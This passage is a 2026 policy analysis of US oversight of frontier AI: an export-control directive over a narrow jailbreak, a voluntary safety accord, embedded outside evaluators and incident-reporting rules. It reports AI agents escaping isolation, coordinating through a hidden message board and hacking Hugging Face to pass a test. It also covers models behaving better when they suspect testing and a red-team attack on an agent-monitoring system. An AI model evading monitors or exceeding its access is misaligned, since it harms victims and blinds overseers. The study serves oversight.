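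The directive restricted use of the models by foreigners, not Americans. But Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling the models for all its customers, and did so.

The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports with both civilian and military uses, as the most likely basis. The act lets Commerce privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has fairly regularly sent chip exporters these "is-informed" letters about particular customers in China. Mayer Brown confirms that Anthropic received one. Anthropic's letter, however, covered every foreigner in the world, a scope Just Security called unprecedented.

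Reuters later saw a copy. Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Export rules restrict sales to such users as well as to weapons programmes, so Commerce may have relied on those rules instead.

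**The evidence.** Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look weak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

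Anthropic also said that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Narrow jailbreaks exist for every model on the market, and Anthropic argued that a general standard of recalling a product over one of them would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

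On the public evidence, the directive looks like an overreaction. If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, the directive did little for security, because an attacker could have got the same help from a rival's model at the time. Officials may have known more than they told the company, but they published nothing to support that.

Anthropic obeyed the directive and negotiated. Its senior technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and in late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. On 30 June, after the directive had lasted 18 days, Lutnick wrote again to tell Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence (letter quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Access to Fable began to return on 1 July (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing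 the model’s return*).

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to the German broadcaster DW. Those promises are broad, and Anthropic was arguably keeping them already. The Cato Institute noted that Fable came back with new guardrails that limited its abilities and sent more requests to weaker models. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell which of these changes satisfied the government, so other developers don't know which ones to copy.

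No court appears to have ruled on the directive. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, lists only its start on 12 June and its revocation on 30 June. A lawsuit would have been difficult. The 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so Anthropic would probably have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. There is a partial precedent from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded a federal appeals panel that export licences for encryption code restrained free speech. But the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

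A statute would not necessarily have brought Fable back sooner, because a provisional order under the July version of the FRONTIER Act could have lasted longer than 18 days. But Anthropic could have asked for a hearing, where the department would have had to support the order with adequate evidence. That would have been hard if the case was as weak as Anthropic claimed.

### A poor tool for stopping dangerous models

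Export controls govern who receives a technology, not whether it is safe enough to release to anyone. A jailbreak that helps a Russian intelligence officer break into a hospital's network would help a criminal in Ohio equally, but the directive left Americans free to use the model. The directive protected against both only because Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality in time. A developer that checked its customers' citizenship in advance could obey the same directive and keep its American service running.

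The tool is also weakest against models whose weights are already public, where a mistake would be hardest to undo. Export rules generally exempt technology that is available to everyone, and Commerce cannot use a letter to retrieve weights that people around the world have downloaded. It also cannot use one to make a Chinese developer withdraw a model. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". The directive removed only two models from that market, both American.

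It affected some use inside the company, which most release rules would not, because Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access too. But the restriction depended on nationality, so American staff could have continued the same work.

### The request to OpenAI and the August framework

In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI faced no public order or licence requirement, but it agreed to a staggered launch, at first only for partners the government had vetted. The arrangement resembled the last stage of the voluntary process in the June executive order, in which officials and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The agencies had not finished designing that process and had until August to do so.

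The two companies got very different treatment. Timing may explain part of the difference, since officials can ask a company to hold back a model before launch, but Fable already had users. Just Security also reported that some people speculated the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. Commerce could have ended that speculation by stating publicly what threat it saw, what a developer had to do about it, and whether other models faced the same restrictions.

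The framework promised in June arrived roughly on time. The White House reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a personal blog post. Goryachev describes a testing period of up to 30 days before public release, but the executive order counts the 30 days back from the first release to trusted partners, which could come weeks earlier. The White House had still not published the framework in September, so outsiders could not check which description was right. The threshold for a covered model is classified.

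The government's review can take 30 days, while June's directive lasted 18. If the review delayed a launch by the full 30 days, fear of a repeat of June could not fully explain why companies take part. They would lose fewer days of sales by launching immediately, even if another directive were certain. But companies can run their own tests during the review, so it may not delay the launch at all. The next directive might also last much longer or come with the loss of government contracts.

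Taking part in government testing does not guarantee that a developer will avoid a directive. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards for weeks before launch. According to the Cato Institute, the company claimed it had been assured that the model was safe. Anthropic could at least have relied on a licence until it was formally revoked.

### The Accord and the SI Force

By September, officials were also worried about models that broke into other systems without any user asking them to. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents from testing. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The name follows a separate order signed that day, in which Trump told federal agencies to replace the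 term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Amazon's warning had set off the June directive.

The Accord calls for four layers of control in each company. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including biological, chemical and hacking risks, during training and deployment, and prevent models from getting into systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that checks that these controls work, and the third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

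The Accord's measures are sensible, and they cover training, which the state laws barely address. But the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and gives no official a role in releasing a model. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is in charge of following this up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, undersecretary of defence Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter,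 2026). None of the four leaders runs CAISI, the office with the most experience of testing frontier models.

In October, the task force took its first action, telling companies to report and fix rogue behaviour by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that delayed notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", but they set no penalty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force discussed no new laws or rules when it formally adopted its charter on 15 October.

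On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. The middle column below is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and who sees the result |
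| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Whether the minimum is the same for every company |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

The auditor deadline therefore requires only a signed contract. According to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". That wording specifies no qualifications, access to models or standard of judgement. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets each company hire someone who reads its paperwork instead of someone who attacks its models.

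The order of the deadlines is odd too. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards for the controls it will examine, and the board committee may meet before the auditor has found anything. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but it would then be checking its own advice. The hiring deadline also comes a year before the Illinois audit duty begins, so these contracts may be evidence against the trade groups' claim that there are no auditors to hire.

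The promises may have slightly more legal force than the White House gives them. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could probably sue the company for deception, but a missed deadline would be much harder to punish.

### Whether a release now needs federal consent

No federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, the June executive order disclaims any such requirement, and the Accord is voluntary. A developer needs federal permission only if Commerce has told it that a model requires an export licence, and then only to provide the model to foreigners. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have not needed that permission since 30 June.

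In practice, a leading American company probably needs the government's tacit consent to release a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. Launching over a clear White House objection would be reckless after what happened to Fable. OpenAI accepted the request about GPT-5.6, and its later Astra model went through the voluntary federal review before release. The MONITOR Act would turn this practice into a formal approval rule. There is little sign that the government expects other models, such as a cheaper version of an existing one, to need its approval, or that it has any system for models that are dangerous mainly because they could help someone make a pathogen.

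It is also unclear which officials a company needs to satisfy. The NSA's director decides which models the review covers, but Lutnick signed the June directive, after Bessent received a warning. The White House made the request to OpenAI, and Clayton now chairs the task force. A developer could satisfy one of these officials and still face an objection from another on launch day. It would then have no obvious place to appeal except to the officials who objected.

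### The administration's defence

The administration describes its approach as cooperation with industry. The White House's fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to advance innovation while strengthening cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure. The order rejects "overly burdensome regulation". When the Fable directive ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

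Officials could make a better case for discretion than they have in public. Discretion lets them act within hours, on intelligence they could not reveal at a hearing. A published threshold for hacking ability might tempt developers to keep their models' scores just below it. Officials can also adapt quickly to new risks. The June order was mainly about people using models to hack, and by September the Accord covered models that got into systems on their own. A statute drafted in the spring could easily have missed the second risk.

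This justifies keeping some of the evidence and the technical tests secret, but not who makes the decision, how long a stop can last or where a company can appeal, because knowing those things would not help an attacker. Courts already review classified evidence in private when they have to, and Congress could let them do the same here.

People who want government to have a veto are among the strongest critics of how the White House has used its power. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group, told Axios that whoever oversees AI companies has to be separate from them, and that the authority should belong to government. The White House has relied mainly on senior officials with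 other jobs, whereas Helen Toner, in the same article, called for a technically capable agency that works closely with companies on how they test their models and manage risk.

Opponents of a veto, including Cato, make a similar complaint about the lack of standards and appeals. Both camps want Congress to limit what officials can do. They disagree about whether a properly limited power to stop a model should exist, and the events of 2026 don't settle that. The Fable directive supports the opponents by showing that officials can misjudge a model or treat companies unequally, but it also supports Third Way's argument that a veto without rules already exists.

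Just Security warned in June that Commerce might have no option except more private, one-off directives unless the government considered broader safety rules. The SI Force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It has asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk that covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). David Sacks co-chairs that council, so the report probably won't recommend a statutory veto.

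## Whether outside evaluators can see enough to judge

A power to stop a dangerous model does little good unless somebody finds the danger. Anthropic's June framework relies on an evaluator to find it, the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on a licensed verifier, and MONITOR's approval rule would need testers who can tell dangerous models from safe ones. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more internal access than before. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, soon found that Anthropic had understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could read.

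### What embedded evaluators may see

Outsiders used to see mainly the model itself. OpenAI has let independent testers try early versions of its models since GPT-4. They tested GPT-5's ability to hack, deceive and plan laboratory work, and how long it could work alone. These testers learn how a model responds to them, but not how the company uses it or what a stronger unreleased model can do.

Embedded evaluators should see more. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a six-member METR team employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

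OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue aims of their own; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

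METR had worked under weaker terms before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR's longer study of AI research at Anthropic began in August, two months before the company announced the new terms.

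| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What the company can do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Require narrow redactions, but not veto them |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| METR's October review of Anthropic's views on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Veto them or redact any part |
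| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews, without trying unreleased models | Redact any non-public information |

OpenAI's arrangement brings in more kinds of expertise, which should help when a model is hard to understand. But an assessor who notices something odd outside the agreed scope may have no right to investigate it. METR's broader access at Anthropic is better for an open-ended search, though nobody else has the same access to catch what METR misses.

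Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners stationed inside large banks. Those examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change, but the law keeps their reports confidential. METR can publish its conclusions, but no government agency has to act on them.

Every evaluator gives attackers another place to steal a developer's secrets from. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models. In May, attackers tried and failed to get internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it spent more on security afterwards. A law that gives evaluators access should require good security, and could let them do the most sensitive work on the developer's own computers.

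### How METR measured the speed of Anthropic's research

Automated AI research is a good test of outside access because the risk builds up inside the company, often before there is anything to release. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR's study of Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and employees' use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could also see when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which helped it place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

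Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly the score rose in two periods:

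acceleration = yearly gain since October 2025 ÷ yearly gain from March 2024 to October 2025

The main analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later gain, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

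The unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump. Outsiders who could see only public models would have had weaker evidence for the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers METR's central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

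METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the speed of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of that increase. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. METR also found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

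In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) roughly estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for a model's progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version.

1. Progress comes from more training computation and from better software. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If computation keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
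2. Software improves when researchers have ideas and test them, and testing also takes computation. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental computation matter equally, so the pace of software progress depends on the square root of labour. To triple that pace with the same computation, Anthropic would need nine times as much labour. To double it, Anthropic would need four times as much.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

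In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees reported, by emoji vote, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The match with Cotra's estimate is encouraging but proves little. METR treated the poll result as very loose evidence, and different assumptions in the first two steps of Cotra's estimate would change it a great deal.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

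Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

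Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could spread the risk that METR was studying. But it does not justify withholding the evidence from government, since an official could read an unredacted copy in private or ask a second evaluator to repeat the analysis with the same data. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

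Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so the cancellation does not show that the answer was embarrassing. But because its access was voluntary, METR could only tell the public that the check had not gone ahead, not carry it out. An agency that capped the computation used for AI research, as Lifland has suggested, would need similar data every few months, whether or not the company wanted to provide it.

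### How far METR has corrected Anthropic

METR had already found mistakes in an earlier Anthropic report. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in May but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had surveyed too few staff, asked questions that were too coarse, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report, but later evidence, including its own tests, led it to agree. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

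The dispute over the August report was about how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's scaling policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

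With this much uncertainty, there is no practical difference between 1.97 and 2. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it suggested that Anthropic was comfortably short of the threshold, which the private report did not support. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thought Anthropic had crossed it.

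Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced the announcement, but it was probably not the only cause. The week before the announcement, Anthropic had already said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Outsiders can get faster results when they find a specific flaw, because it is harder for a company to dispute than an estimate of acceleration. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

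In all these cases the company had agreed to let outsiders look. METR improved Anthropic's evidence and exposed an overly reassuring claim, but the second correction came almost three months after the company's August report, a long time when a developer can release two models in a season. These cases also don't show what would happen at a developer that refused to cooperate, where a legal right of access would matter most.

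### Who pays, and who chooses

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, but it used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data. It has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Most of its funding comes from other sources, and in August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies, which it needs for this kind of work. One member of the team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, which was the right response. But very few people know enough to do these evaluations, and the developers want to hire many of them. A cooling-off period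 would help, but one that is too long could discourage people from becoming evaluators.

A developer that hires commercial evaluators can shop around for a favourable review, which can do a lot of damage even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of five evaluators has an 80% chance of noticing, independently of the others. An evaluator chosen at random will miss the danger 20% of the time. But if the developer can get private opinions from all five and publish the most reassuring one, it will have a favourable review 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). A law could make this harder by requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission, including those they abandon.

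Some of the best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on several hundred plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

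Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a falsely favorable audit.

This is strong evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. The researchers made several changes at once, so it isn't clear which helped most. The repeated measurements may have been especially important, but they are harder to copy for AI. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but nobody can measure the true probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. A second evaluator can at least repeat the first one's tests, such as trying the same attacks on a model's safeguards.

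Pooled funds would stop a developer from using its fees to reward a friendly evaluator, but on their own they would still let it choose one. Random assignment would remove that choice, but it needs enough evaluators, and with METR and three others already working inside OpenAI, there may not be many without an existing relationship to some developer. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, though a developer could still look for the most lenient licensed firm.

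Rotation would stop evaluators from getting too close to a company. American law already requires the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit to change after five years. But a new evaluator has to learn how the company works. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and by November 2026 it knew which claims to question. Rotating only the people in charge would keep more of that knowledge than replacing the whole organisation. Congress would probably do best to combine a pooled fund with random assignment and use licensing to set a minimum standard.

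### Why a test can miss a danger

An honest evaluator with full access can still get the wrong answer. Getting a model to produce a working attack shows that it can, but failing to get one may mean either that the model is incapable or that the tester didn't try hard enough. Evaluators call getting a model's best performance "elicitation", which can involve better instructions, extra software tools, further training or more attempts.

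Outside evaluators often have too little time. When OpenAI was preparing its o3 model in 2025, METR had relatively little time to test it and expected that more elicitation would raise its scores, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported. Evaluators can also miss an ability by making too few attempts. If a model can complete a difficult laboratory planning task 5% of the time, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success, but a user who makes 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

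Tests of safeguards have the same problem in reverse. If testers try 300 attacks and none works, the true success rate could still be about 1%, since a rate that high would produce this result about one time in twenty. That rate might be acceptable if a successful attack only makes the model swear, but not if it gets the model to help someone make a pathogen.

A model may also behave better than it would in ordinary use if it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

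If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, though this does not prove that it behaves badly there. Suppose a model misuses a password in 5% of cases when it treats a task as real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in nine out of ten test cases, evaluators will see misuse in only 0.5% of test cases, a tenth of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate.

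Embedded evaluators can partly get around this by looking at records of the model's real work inside the company, where it has fewer cues that it is being tested. They can also ask what the developer trained the model on. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, which compared the model with pre-release versions. It also lists a separate call for third parties to assess training runs. Evaluators who can follow a training run are more likely to find out whether the developer fixed a bad behavior or just trained the model not to show it in tests.

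The science of evaluating AI risk is still immature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that it does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. There are no accepted measures for loss of control, and companies seldom make claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove. This is a problem for all three federal bills, but a bigger one for a rule that forbids release until a model passes. Demonstrating a danger gives officials good grounds to stop a model, but failing to find one gives them much weaker grounds to approve it.

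### Whether government could do the testing

CAISI has about $15 million for the year and less than a third of its British counterpart's staff. It can run useful tests on the models that developers send it, but it would struggle to watch every company closely. METR's new funding commitments are nearly five times CAISI's annual budget, although donors may pay them over several years.

METR's study gives a rough idea of how much work it would take for government to assess the five or so frontier developers itself, as Khan suggests. The study took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, to answer one question at one company. If government did a similar study twice a year for each of the four main risks at each of five developers, the 40 studies would take 1,100 person-weeks, or about 24 people working 46 weeks a year.

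It could instead put six people inside each company, as METR has done at Anthropic, which would take 30 people in total. If each cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $15 million. That would use all of CAISI's current budget, leaving nothing for computing or classified work, but it is only 15% of the $100 million that Third Way wants CAISI to have. Congress could easily afford this, but hiring would still be the main difficulty because METR and the developers would be competing for the same people.

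Government evaluators would have important advantages beyond access to classified intelligence. They would not need a developer's goodwill to get their next assignment. If a law gave them the power, they could require checks like the one Anthropic dropped. They could also read the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, and an official who leaked it could go to prison.

The main argument against relying on government evaluators is that politicians can interfere with what they publish. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, whereas METR, a private evaluator, publicly contradicted Anthropic in November. If CAISI were the only evaluator, the White House could hide a bad result for a company it favoured or exaggerate one for a company it disliked. Private evaluators can be biased too, but no single official can silence them all.

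Because there are so few developers, government should probably do the core testing and use outside evaluators to check that work. CAISI could pay METR, Apollo Research and others from a common fund, assign them to companies, and let them publish without its approval. This would use expertise that government cannot hire, without letting developers choose who examines them.

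## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

Even good evaluators will miss some dangers, so officials may learn of them only when a model misbehaves. California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. In summer 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

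The outcome depended on a few words in the definition. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

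Only the fourth can apply before anyone gets hurt. New York and Illinois largely follow California's definition.

Two earlier bills, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, also covered events that demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster, such as a model acting without a user's request. Winshell reported in 2025 that California had limited its rule on hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill still covered potential harm. New York dropped the wording on potential harm when it rewrote the act.

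The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, counts any loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights as an incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. Anthropic's framework also counts the theft of weights without any injury, but it counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines that vary by type of incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives two of them, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI's own proposals, which Lehane set out in September, focus on warning the victims.

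| | State laws | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's proposals | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Tampering with or theft of weights; catastrophic harm; loss of control; dangerous deception of the developer | Same four | Same four, with narrower wording on weights | A model gets past another organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys its systems or data; other federal triggers undefined | Serious security breach; death; serious harm; disruption of critical infrastructure |
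| Must harm have occurred? | Yes, except for deception | Only for the catastrophic harm trigger | Yes for loss of control; no for stolen weights or deception | No injury needed, but the model must have got in | Not for a security breach |
| Do internal models count? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear if the developer never releases the model |
| Deadline | California 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk; New York 72 hours, and apparently Illinois too | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 15 days | "Prompt" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
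| Recipient | A state emergency or financial services agency; in urgent cases, the police or another authority | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; in urgent cases, the police | A federal agency | The affected party; federal recipient unspecified | EU AI Office and national authorities |
| Confidential? | Yes | Yes, but state attorneys general can opt in to receive reports | Yes, but shared with other agencies and national laboratories | Not specified | Yes |
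| Must the developer warn affected parties? | No | No | No | Yes, in writing | No |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline of the summer's attack. In May and June, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. Its agents, copies of a model working on separate tasks, were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they found they could use an internal store of software packages to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

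An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Their staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the system and resumed the hacking tests, and within days the agents had a new message board.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials left exposed online. The agents used these and several unknown software flaws to break into the company's servers, looking for help with a test they were struggling to pass. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

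Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 20 July the company connected the attack to its own models. It told Hugging Face and the public the next day. Once its security staff knew what had happened, OpenAI disclosed it sooner than any of the proposed deadlines would have required. The delay came earlier, when a warning inside the company did not reach the people who needed it.

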